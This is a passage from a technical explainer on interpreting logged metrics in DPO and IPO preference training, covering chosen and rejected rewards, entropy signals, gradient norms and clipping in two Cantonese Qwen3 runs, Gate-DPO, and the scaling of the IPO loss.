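$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

A simplified example with three tokens shows how this can reveal something that the chosen reward can't:

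| Stage | Token in the chosen response | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.57 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The chosen response's token loses probability throughout the run, so the chosen reward only falls. The entropy first rises, as the alternatives become closer to it in probability, and then falls as one of them becomes dominant. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy often began to fall at about the same time as the win probability. This reversal matters more than the entropy's absolute level, since a confident model has low entropy before training too.

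The second signal is the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. In the hinge-loss runs, this total shrank as probability moved to less likely tokens, but entropy kept rising, so the first signal did not reveal the problem. A model in this state writes more randomly and may switch languages mid-answer. How much this matters depends on the sampling settings. Shi and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 75% of the probability, so a token outside the top ten could appear only where the top ten held less than 75%.

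The evidence for both signals is that their curves turn or decline along with the win probability. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training automatically when the entropy falls below a threshold, but the right threshold would probably differ between models and tasks. The entropy that TRL logs covers the whole vocabulary, so it rises when probability moves outside the top ten tokens and can't replace either signal. Both signals take little extra computation because the software already has the next-token probabilities.

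### Why a negative chosen reward can be normal

Before DPO, many developers first fine-tune the model on the chosen responses alone and use the result as the reference. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the chosen reward should then fall. Their argument uses an identity for responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

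A KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. So the average reward of the reference model's own responses is zero at the start and negative after any change, including an improvement. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best response has become more probable, but the average log-ratio is 0.5 × log 1.2 + 0.2 × log 0.5, or about −0.05.

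If the reference model has been fine-tuned so that the chosen responses resemble samples from it, the chosen reward estimates −β times the KL divergence between the reference and the trained model. A negative value then shows only that the trained model has moved away from the reference. Its size indicates how far. For example, a chosen reward of −0.5 at β = 0.1 suggests a divergence of about 5 nats.

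*From r to Q* compares two DPO runs of Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries. When the model was first fine-tuned on the chosen summaries, the chosen and rejected rewards both fell during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without this fine-tuning, the chosen reward stayed above zero and had little trend.

Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because displacement also occurs without it. Razin and colleagues found displacement in base models that had not been fine-tuned, and Pipano and colleagues found it when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on Reddit summaries. The identity also assumes that the chosen responses are typical samples from the reference, which is only roughly true after fine-tuning on a limited set of them.

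### Do the findings conflict?

Tang's rule conflicts with the advice suggested by the results of Shi and colleagues. A developer who kept only checkpoints with a positive chosen reward would have discarded many of the better ones in the Cohere experiments, where a slight fall in the likelihood of the preferred response went with better output. The findings themselves are easier to reconcile, because the experiments differ in several ways.

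One difference is that a customer-service action is often a short tool call, and only one or two calls may be correct. If the right call has a probability of 0.5, a fall of 1.4 nats takes it to 0.12, and the model will usually do something else. The 200-token response in the earlier example, however, had a log-probability of −139, or a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰, so the model would practically never have written it anyway. Making that exact text less likely does no harm if other good answers take its place. The same fall also matters less when it is spread over more tokens. The trivia results fit this explanation, since factual questions also have few correct answers.

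Whether the preferred response becomes less likely also depends on the source of the data. Tang's chosen actions came from the starting model, which had not been fine-tuned on them, and were selected for success. Training should make successful actions more common, so it is reasonable to expect a positive chosen reward there. In the Pythia run with fine-tuning, the reference had already learned to imitate the chosen summaries, so a negative chosen reward was to be expected. The preferred response can still become less likely when the data comes from the model itself. The refusal pairs also came from the models being trained, and the problem there was that both responses were usually refusals.

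Training length may explain even more. In Pipano and colleagues' four-epoch run, many chosen responses had lost probability after the first epoch, but the win rate fell below 50% only later. Of the chosen responses that fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in every later epoch. The chosen reward therefore fell from a harmless level to a harmful one without changing sign, so its sign could not show when the damage began. *ACPO* (2026) describes a DPO run on an image-and-text model in which the chosen reward first rose and then declined markedly after step 1,000, so even its sign would have depended on when a developer checked it.

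Pipano and colleagues also tested a loss that limits the fall. It multiplies β by π_ref/π for each response, so a response that has lost half its probability has twice the β. With this loss, only 4.21% of the chosen responses that fell in the first epoch kept falling. The win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% for all four epochs, below the 51.8% that DPO reached after one epoch. Limiting the fall prevented the later damage but did not improve the best model, as one would expect if a small fall is harmless.

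It is unclear how large a fall is too large. Pipano and colleagues proved that the DPO loss is consistent with an objective whose best solution lowers the log-probability of every response in the dataset by at least 1 nat (to at most 37% of its original probability), as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. The 1.4-nat fall in Tang's second run is unremarkable by that standard. The one-word experiments, in which Llama-3-8B lost nearly all the probability of "Yes" and still agreed, are also evidence against any fixed threshold.

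### Unnormalised rewards and a few outlier tokens

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall in the preferred response's likelihood to the absence of the normalising term Z, which cancels out of the DPO loss. The loss therefore doesn't penalise shifting both responses' rewards by the same amount.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and one training pair in which B is preferred to A. Suppose training lowers the raw scores of A and B to 0.2 and 0.25 and leaves C at 0.3. B now scores higher than A, but the three scores add up to only 0.75. Dividing each score by this total to get probabilities raises C from 0.3 to 0.4, although no annotator compared C with another response.

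A language model's probabilities always add up to 1, as the paper acknowledges, so the model is never literally unnormalised. The example instead shows that the loss does not constrain the pair's combined probability, as in the earlier table with three responses. Im and colleagues therefore add a penalty when this combined probability, adjusted for length, moves away from its starting value. The penalty still allows either response to become more likely as the other becomes less likely.

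They trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against GPT-4, corrected for length:

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with the penalty (N-DPO) | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| DPO plus supervised loss on chosen responses | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |

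N-DPO kept the chosen responses of the Llama model close to their original likelihood, and it had a higher win rate than DPO on all three models. It also raised the Llama model's average score on general knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.0 points, whereas DPO lowered it by 3.3. Some of the gain in win rate may come from averaging log-probabilities over tokens, which N-DPO also does, but adding the penalty improved results more than averaging alone.

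The supervised loss did worse than plain DPO on all three models, even though it raises the likelihood of the chosen responses. Llama's 4.1% is so far below the starting model that poor settings may partly explain it. On Mistral, however, the supervised loss gave the largest improvement on the knowledge and reasoning tests, at 3.9 points. This resembles the trade-off that Shi and colleagues found between factual recall and open-ended answers.

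When reading a log, it is more useful to know which tokens became less likely. In the Llama model trained with DPO, most tokens had a log-ratio between −2.5 and +2.5, but the lowest token in a response was typically around −10. A single token can therefore cause a fall larger than the average one in Tang's worst run. This hardly affects the output if the token is an unusual word that the model would rarely write, but if it is the name of the tool to call, the model will choose the wrong tool. The logged average is the same in both cases, so a developer who sees a falling chosen reward should list the tokens with the lowest log-ratios before deciding whether to stop.

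### Reading the two rewards separately

Dividing both rewards by β makes runs with different values of β comparable. In Tang's table, for example, the rejected reward in the third run is about twice that in the first, but the log-probability of the rejected actions fell nearly three times as much, by about 41 nats compared with 14.

The average of the chosen and rejected rewards estimates −β times the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model, provided that the reference model generated both responses in each pair, the developer picked them at random, and the pairs are held out. The estimate does not depend on which response the annotator preferred. The average should be negative in any run that has changed the model, so a chosen reward slightly above zero with a rejected reward far below it is compatible with a large move away from the reference.

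Both rewards can also rise. This may be harmless if both responses are good summaries and one is slightly better. But if the rejected responses are unsafe, a rising rejected reward means the model has become more likely to produce them, even as the margin and accuracy improve. For safety data, the rejected reward should be checked separately, ideally on held-out prompts, along with a count of how often the model refuses.

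A run with a positive chosen reward isn't necessarily healthy either. The forum user's chosen reward of +15, which may reflect memorisation, would easily have passed Tang's test.

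## Gradient norms in two DPO runs of a Cantonese model

A widely fluctuating gradient norm is the usual sign of instability, but it can also mean that a run has almost nothing left to learn. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2026) reports the gradient norms, accuracies and rewards of two DPO runs, along with tests of the trained models' output. The norm stayed near 50 in one run but varied over four orders of magnitude in the other, with some steps logged at zero.

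The models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, adapted to reason and answer in Cantonese. The smaller has 8 billion parameters. The larger, 30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token.

### The fault that DPO had to repair

These models write out their reasoning in a tagged block before they answer, but supervised fine-tuning had damaged this behaviour. Cheng and colleagues had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8B model's training examples, leaving an empty block in each, so that the model could still answer without reasoning. As a result, it left the block empty too often. When they sampled four responses to each of 60,850 prompts, 64.5% of the 8B model's responses contained no reasoning, compared with 13.2% of the 30B model's.

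The preference pairs came from these samples. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored every response, and a composite score combined that score with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. For each prompt, the best eligible response was the chosen one and the worst of the others was the rejected one. The chosen response also had to have the longer final answer.

Both runs used β = 0.1, a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a clipping threshold of 1.0 and a single pass through the data.

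| | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 11,594 | 13,946 |
| Pairs per step | 16 | 32 |
| Steps | 724 | 435 |
| Pairs that differ in having a reasoning block | 88.1% | 1.3% |
| Held-out accuracy | 98.5% at step 100, 99.2% at the end | 92.6% |
| Logged chosen reward | about 95 | about 95 |
| Logged rejected reward | −75.9 | +22.6 |
| Gradient norm before clipping | swings over four orders of magnitude | about 50 throughout |

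By step 100, the 8B run had gone through 14% of its data and less than 20% of its learning rate summed over all steps. The remaining steps raised held-out accuracy by 0.7 points, or about four of the 610 held-out pairs.

### Shortcuts in the pairs

In most of the 8B pairs, the chosen response contains reasoning and the rejected one has an empty reasoning block. The two responses first differ at the token after the opening tag, where the model either closes the block or starts to reason. Training can give all these pairs a positive margin by making the closing tag less likely there. This change has the same effect on any prompt, including the held-out ones, so the high accuracy is not a sign of memorisation.

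This token also helps explain why the chosen rewards match across the two runs while the rejected rewards differ so much. Suppose the 8B model starts with a 35.5% chance of reasoning, its average over all prompts. Raising that to 100% adds only 1.04 nats to the log-probability of the chosen response, while the log-probability of an empty block can fall without limit. The rest of the chosen reward must come from other tokens. Chosen responses in the 8B data average about 2,000 tokens, so a rise of 95 nats makes each token about 5% more probable on average.

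In the 30B pairs, both responses are usually complete and well formed, and training made both more likely. The way the responses were sampled may have contributed to this. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. Both settings favour tokens that already have a high probability under the model, so if training simply concentrates more probability on those tokens, both responses will become more likely.

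Both datasets contain a second shortcut, answer length. The chosen response always has the longer final answer, so a rule that picks the longer one would rank every pair correctly. The held-out pairs share this bias, so neither run's accuracy measures how much of what the model learned was about quality rather than length.

### What the models wrote

HKCanto-Eval is a multiple-choice benchmark of Cantonese language, Hong Kong culture and general knowledge. The table gives the average scores, along with the total length of reasoning on eight test prompts.

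| | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark before supervised fine-tuning | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| Benchmark after supervised fine-tuning | 49.0 | 61.9 |
| Benchmark after DPO | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| Reasoning tokens after supervised fine-tuning | 211 | 1,266 |
| Reasoning tokens after DPO | 2,652 | 2,580 |

After DPO, the 8B model reasoned on all eight prompts and had recovered half of the benchmark score it had lost. The 30B model's gain came almost entirely from MMLU, a test of general knowledge in English, where its score rose by 15.9 points. Before DPO, this model often reached an answer and then repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. The share of its benchmark responses that hit the token limit fell from 24.9% to 12.5%.

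DPO also made the models wordier. The benchmark requires responses to contain only the letter of the answer. The share that complied was 99% before supervised fine-tuning, 70% after it and 10% after DPO. On a Hong Kong law test, the 30B model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 because 29 of its 84 responses did not start with an answer letter, as the scoring program required. Cheng and colleagues attribute the wordiness to how they selected pairs, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following instructions. The benchmark scores after DPO therefore understate the models' knowledge by an unknown amount.

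They remark that both runs "would be reported as successful" judging by their curves, and they evaluated the stage on generated text instead. The gradient norm was also a poor guide to which run had gone better. The 8B model gained 10.2 points despite its alarming curve, while the 30B model gained 2.3 with a steady one. Much of that difference probably reflects how much damage there was to repair, since a missing reasoning block is easy to restore.

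### Whether the logged rewards include β

The gradient weight of a pair, σ(−βh), depends on the margin, βh. The difference between the logged rewards is about 171 for the 8B run, and the paper reports 74.2 for the 30B run. Both numbers could be margins, or they could be log-ratio gaps not yet multiplied by β.

Cheng and colleagues trained with NeMo-RL, NVIDIA's open-source library for this kind of training, so its code shows how their logged rewards were calculated. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025), the reward of a response is the trained model's log-probability minus the reference model's, summed over tokens. The software logs the averages of these sums and multiplies by β only afterwards, inside the loss. The documentation of a later version, NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.loss.loss_functions*, also places β outside the difference between the two rewards.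 In TRL, the logged rewards include β.

The ceiling on implicit reward gives an independent check on whether the logged 95 includes β. If it did, the average chosen response would have gained 950 nats of log-probability, or nearly half a nat for each of its 2,000 tokens. The reference model wrote these responses itself at a low temperature, so the most they could gain was probably less than that. Even if the ceiling were higher, the trained model would have to predict long responses it had never seen almost word for word to reach 950 nats. A gain of 95 nats is far more plausible.

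| | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Logged chosen reward minus rejected reward | 171 | 74.2 |
| Margin at β = 0.1 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| Gradient weight at that margin | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weight if the log had included β | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 6 × 10⁻³³ |

In both runs, a pair with the average margin is saturated. However, someone who mistook the logged rewards for margins would get the weights wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude.

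### How a few misranked pairs hold up the norm

The 30B run's gradient norm stayed near 50, although a weight of 6 × 10⁻⁴ would suggest a tiny gradient. That figure is the weight at the average margin, which is far below the average weight. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) warn about this difference in *Gradient-Gated DPO* and compute the weight for each pair before averaging. In the 30B run, 7.4% of held-out pairs are misranked, and each has a weight of at least 0.5. These pairs alone bring the average weight to at least 0.037, over 60 times the weight in the table.

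The gradient of a batch therefore depends largely on whether the batch contains a misranked pair. The next table uses one minus the held-out accuracy as the probability that a pair is misranked, which is reasonable because each run saw every pair only once. It also assumes that the gradients of different pairs have equal lengths before weighting and unrelated directions, so their combined length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A misranked pair has a weight of 0.9, and every other pair has the weight that corresponds to the average margin.

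| | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misranked pairs in a batch | 0.13 | 2.4 |
| Batches with no misranked pair | 88% | 9% |
| Combined length at the first step, all weights 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Late batch with one misranked pair | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Late batch with two misranked pairs | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Late batch with none | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 |

In the 30B run, nine in ten batches contain at least one misranked pair. A late batch with two of them has nearly half the gradient norm of the first batch, although the other 30 of its 32 pairs contribute almost nothing. This would account for much of the norm's steadiness. In the 8B run, most batches have no misranked pair, and their gradient norm is close to zero. When a batch has one such pair, the norm returns to about half its starting level. Real margins vary around the average, so the norm also takes values between these extremes.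 The steps logged at zero probably had very small norms that the software rounded.

The smaller batch is only a minor cause of the jumps in the 8B curve. Even with 32 pairs per batch, 77% of the 8B batches would have no misranked pair.

### Clipping at nearly every step

During supervised fine-tuning, the 30B model's gradient norm settled at about 0.37. In DPO it was about 135 times higher, and much of the difference comes from the loss function. NeMo-RL's ordinary supervised loss averages over all tokens in the batch, whereas its DPO loss by default uses log-probabilities summed over a whole response. Chosen responses in the 30B data have about 3,000 tokens. At the first step, DPO multiplies the summed gradient by β and by the weight of 0.5, which makes it about 150 times the average gradient per token. A clipping threshold of 1.0 that rarely affects supervised fine-tuning can therefore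 clip nearly every step of a healthy DPO run.

Clipping a norm of 50 to 1.0 multiplies the whole gradient by 0.02. It looks drastic, but with the Adam optimiser it changes little. (The paper names Adam or its variant AdamW for the stages before and after DPO, and DPO presumably used one of them too.) For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square. With common settings, and leaving out a correction for the first steps, the update is

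$$m_t=0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t,\qquad v_t=0.999\,v_{t-1}+0.001\,g_t^2,\qquad \Delta\theta_t=-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient is multiplied by 0.02, m and √v both shrink by the same factor, and the update stays the same. In the 30B run, where the norm hardly varied, training with a threshold of 1.0 should have been almost the same as training without clipping.

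A sudden spike does not cancel in this way, because m reacts to it much faster than v. Consider one parameter whose gradient has been 1 for a long time, jumps to 100 for a single step and then returns to 1:

| Step | m | √v | Size of update, in units of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| At the spike | 10.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 step later | 9.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 steps later | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
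| 50 steps later | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The parameter moves too far for more than ten steps, then too little for a long time because the spike takes thousands of steps to decay from v. Clipping prevents both problems by shrinking the spike before it enters m and v, although the update may still point in a bad direction.

Clipping had a less obvious effect in the 8B run. Cheng and colleagues write that most steps in the run carried no information and that clipping was active at nearly every step. These claims are mostly compatible, because clipping keeps the updates large until a batch is almost completely saturated. If an unsaturated batch has a gradient norm of 50, a batch can lose 97% of its gradient and still exceed the threshold of 1.0, so the optimiser receives a gradient of the same length as before. Only the steps that fell below the threshold, which became frequent after the first fifth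 of the epoch, gave the optimiser a smaller gradient.

It also means that late in the run a single misranked pair could determine the direction of a full-length gradient, and so have as much influence as 16 pairs had at the start. Pairs that are still misranked when accuracy is 99% are more likely than others to have wrong labels. Much of the late training may therefore have fitted the model to the judge's mistakes, although the falling learning rate limited the harm. A developer could check this by logging the highest weight in each batch and the pair it belongs to.

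### Telling saturation from instability

Saturation and instability both make the gradient norm jump, so the level it jumps from is important. In a saturated run, the norm falls far below its early level and sometimes jumps back to it. Accuracy is close to 100% and the loss is close to zero except in the batches where the norm jumps. In an unstable run, the norm rises far above its early level, and other curves usually change with it.

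The same project had a real divergence after DPO, when Cheng and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program can check. In the first attempt at the second part of this stage, the 30B model's gradient norm reached 643, compared with a median of 0.3 in the 8B model's run of the same part. The entropy of the 30B model's output fell by 82% over 115 steps, which means its output was becoming less varied, but its validation reward climbed to 0.492, higher than in any later attempt. The software that generated responses and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities, and this attempt had no correction for the difference. The second attempt had the correction and a stable gradient norm, but its entropy still fell by 54%. The fourth attempt succeeded with the correction, a lower learning rate and looser limits on raising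 the probability of unlikely tokens.

No fixed threshold for the gradient norm would work in both stages, because a value of 50 was normal in the 30B model's DPO run but would have needed urgent attention during its reinforcement learning.

A spike can also come from unusual data. During continued pre-training on Cantonese text, the 8B and 30B models had spikes at the same steps. Both models trained on the same batches in the same order, so the cause had to be in those batches. A higher learning rate made the spikes larger but did not move them. A developer could run a similar test on DPO by repeating part of a run with the same data order and a lower learning rate. If the same batches still produce spikes, the developer should look at the pairs in them first.

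### Whether rejected responses cause exploding gradients

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that DPO has a built-in source of instability. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, π_w and π_l, and find

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial \pi_l}{\partial L/\partial \pi_w}=-\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the derivative for the rejected response is 100 times larger. As the rejected response's probability π_l approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit (for β below 1) and the derivative for the chosen response vanishes. The paper concludes that DPO gradually stops raising the chosen response's probability and only lowers the rejected one's, while probability spreads to responses outside the data.

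An optimiser changes parameters, though, and these affect a response's probability through its log-probability. In the DPO gradient, both log-probabilities have the same weight, which shrinks as the gap widens. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues similarly conclude that, for single tokens, the gradients from both responses are on the same scale. The exploding derivative would therefore not cause a spike in the logged norm.

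The rejected response's gradient does tend to grow longer as its tokens become unlikely, but only up to a limit. Raising a token's logit (the score from which the model computes its probability, p) by a small amount raises its log-probability by 1 − p times that amount. This factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. The growth can unbalance the updates, as in the examples of gradient entanglement, but saturated batches are a simpler explanation for the volatile gradient norm of the 8B Cantonese run.

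As predicted, in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, the chosen responses became more likely and then less likely, while responses that were in no pair became more likely. Yan and colleagues then trained two Baichuan2 models on 5,826 pairs of answers to maths problems, varying where the responses came from. "Own" responses came from the 33B model, which is closely related to the 13B one. The others were the dataset's solutions or the output of a weaker Qwen model. The table shows the share of fully correct answers, averaged over two tests, and the fall in the rejected response's log-probability per token.

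| Chosen / rejected | 13B: correct | 13B: fall | 33B: correct | 33B: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2% | | 44.5% | |
| Own / own | 37.1% | 0.06 | 47.5% | 0.004 |
| Dataset / own | 32.9% | 0.31 | 44.2% | 0.07 |
| Own / Qwen | 28.3% | 0.17 | 44.5% | 0.31 |
| Dataset / Qwen | 26.8% | 0.12 | 46.6% | 0.08 |

For both models, training on their own responses gave the best results and the smallest fall. Yan and colleagues attribute the better results to the slower decline of the rejected response, but the other rows don't support this, since the 13B model's second-best score came with the largest fall. A remedy based on the same idea lowers β from 0.1 to 0.08 for rejected responses only. It raised the 33B model's score on one test from 29.9% to 30.1%, a gain smaller than the standard error, which is about one point with 2,000 questions.

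Both responses in every Cantonese pair were the model's own, and the 8B run still saturated within a fraction of an epoch. Using a model's own responses does little to prevent saturation if a single token separates the two responses in most pairs.

When Yan and colleagues trained for a second epoch on the maths pairs, training accuracy reached 100% and the loss fell almost to zero. They interpreted this as overfitting, but training accuracy also reached 100% in the 8B Cantonese run, on pairs the model had never seen.

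### Gradient-gated DPO

Mouiche and Bahi start from a related concern, that DPO keeps pushing down rejected responses which are already very unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_w-g\,r_l\,]\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big)$$

Here r_w and r_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, without β, and s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.05 at s = 0.04. The software treats the gate as a constant when it computes gradients, so training can't lower the loss by changing the gate. Another version computes s from the least likely tenth of the tokens, with a threshold of 0.005.

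Suppose the chosen response has lost 2 nats, the rejected one has lost 30, and s is 0.04. At β = 0.1, the ordinary margin is 2.8 and both responses have a gradient weight of 0.06. With the gate, the effective margin is about −0.06, so the weight rises to 0.51 for the chosen response and falls to 0.02 for the rejected one. The gate therefore delays saturation and also protects the rejected response.

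The experiments used four models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and two datasets. The table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia 410M on HH-RLHF, where ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses the most. "Unrelated" responses were neither the chosen nor the rejected response in the pair.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | 14.5 | −27.6 |
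| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | 8.5 | −7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −7.3 | 8.5 | −1.4 |

DPO has the widest gap and by far the largest losses elsewhere. IPO and Gate-DPO have equal gaps, but Gate-DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and barely changes that of unrelated ones. Over the first 4,500 training examples, the average gradient weight fell by 43.5% with DPO and by 24.8% with Gate-DPO. The gate slowed saturation in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, which had little saturation to begin with.

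The evidence that the gate improves generated text is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but on only 30 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about nine points. The comparisons also share prompts and models, so the 32 results are not independent.

Mouiche and Bahi also point out that this kind of damage can occur without a large gradient norm, so clipping doesn't prevent it. Because the weights shrink as the gap widens, the norm may even fall while unrelated responses lose probability.

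The default gate would probably have done little for the 8B Cantonese run. The rejected responses averaged about 730 tokens, so a fall of 76 nats lowers the geometric mean of their token probabilities by only a tenth. Since the model had generated these responses itself, the mean was probably far above 0.1 before and after. The version based on the least likely tenth of tokens would also miss a collapse confined to the few tokens around an empty reasoning block. An easier precaution is to count, before training, how many pairs a trivial rule can separate. In the 8B data, a rule based on the presence of reasoning would have separated 88.1% of pairs, and one based on answer length would have separated all of them.

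## Loss scale in IPO: summed or averaged log-probabilities

The two Cantonese DPO runs ended with average log-ratio gaps of 171 and 74 nats, although any gap above zero counts as correct. When all the labels on a pair agree, the DPO loss sets no limit on the gap. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) limits it by fitting the gap to a fixed target. How far the model can move under that target depends on β and on whether the software sums or averages log-probabilities over a response's tokens. A developer can hardly tell from the loss curve which of the two the software does.

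### Why IPO has a target

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) starts from a case with two responses, one of which every annotator prefers. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a preference probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward, so the best model under DPO gives the other response a probability of zero. This holds for any value of β, even though a larger β is supposed to keep the model closer to its reference.

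Limited data makes this case common. Even if only 80% of annotators would prefer a response, the few who label the pair may all choose it, and most datasets have only one label per pair. Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less from this than DPO, which has no separate reward model, because RLHF's reward model usually underfits the labels and so keeps its rewards finite.

In their analysis, DPO maximises the log-odds of a response being preferred, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1, so raising a preference probability from 98% to 99% is worth about 18 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. IPO maximises the probability itself, which makes the two improvements equally valuable. (The "identity" in its name is the function that leaves the probability unchanged.)

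The algebra then leads to a regression in which each pair appears twice. With the chosen response first, the target for the gap is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the target is 0. Reversing the order only changes the sign of h, so the average of the two squared errors is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+h^2\Big]=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so it can be dropped. At β = 0.1, the two targets are 10 and 0, and the combined target is 5.

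If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and annotators are unanimous, IPO ends up giving the preferred response 99.3% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases. Azar and colleagues also trained toy models with three possible responses and one label for each pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 steps, DPO gave A almost all the probability at every β they tried, whereas a large β kept IPO close to the reference.

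"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences", which introduced IPO, includes no language-model training. It proves that the IPO loss has a single best solution only if the dataset covers every response the reference model can produce. Otherwise infinitely many models reach the target equally well, so IPO does not prevent unseen responses from gaining probability. IPO still appeared less prone to over-optimisation than DPO in the Pythia runs.

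*RLHF and alternatives* (2024), a blog series by the data-labelling company Argilla, reports that DPO co-author Eric Mitchell answered the paper with a one-page note defending DPO and proposing changes to its regularisation.

### The noise floor of a squared loss

Disagreement between annotators puts a floor under the IPO loss, as it does for DPO. Let c be the target and h the gap in favour of response A, and suppose that a share p of annotators prefers A to B. When a label favours B, the gap in favour of the chosen response is −h. The expected loss is therefore

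$$p\,(h-c)^2+(1-p)\,(h+c)^2$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the best gap, and substituting it gives the floor:

$$h^*=c\,(2p-1),\qquad L_{\min}=4c^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

With c = 5 and p = 0.75, the best gap is 2.5 and the floor is 18.75. The loss starts at 25, so it can fall by only a quarter unless the model memorises labels. If the curve levels off near 19, the model may already have learned everything it can without memorising them.

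| Share preferring A | Best gap under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best gap under IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 | 18.75 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 | 9 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 | 0.99 |
| 100% | unlimited | 5 | 0 |

This floor is easier to estimate than DPO's. Two annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the floor is 2c² times the rate of disagreement. Because the floor is linear in that rate, it doesn't matter whether all pairs are equally contentious or some are easy and others evenly split. If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, the IPO floor is half the starting loss, or 12.5. For DPO, the same agreement rate gave only a range, from 0.347 to 0.416. The human raters in the original DPO experiments agreed 65% of the time, which would put the IPO floor at 17.5.

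Real runs can stay well above the floor, because the average squared loss has two parts:

$$\text{mean loss}=(\text{mean }h-c)^2+\text{variance of }h$$

If the average gap is exactly 5 but the gaps have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the loss is 100, four times its starting value. The IPO loss can therefore rise because a few long responses have gaps that overshoot the target, even if the model ranks the pairs correctly. A single pair at h = 50 has a loss of 2,025.

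### The same target at several scales

Papers and software write the IPO loss in different ways, and the written form determines the logged number. The table uses β = 0.1.

| Written form | Loss at the start | Gap at the minimum | Floor at p = 0.75 | Upward push on h at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (h − 5)² | 25 | 5 | 18.75 | 10 |
| β(h − 5)² | 2.5 | 5 | 1.875 | 1 |
| (βh − ½)² | 0.25 | 5 | 0.1875 | 0.1 |
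| (βh − 1)² | 1 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

Azar and colleagues include the extra factor of β in their final formula, which gives a starting loss of 2.5. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) uses the form (βh − ½)². These two forms and (h − 5)² all train towards the same gap.

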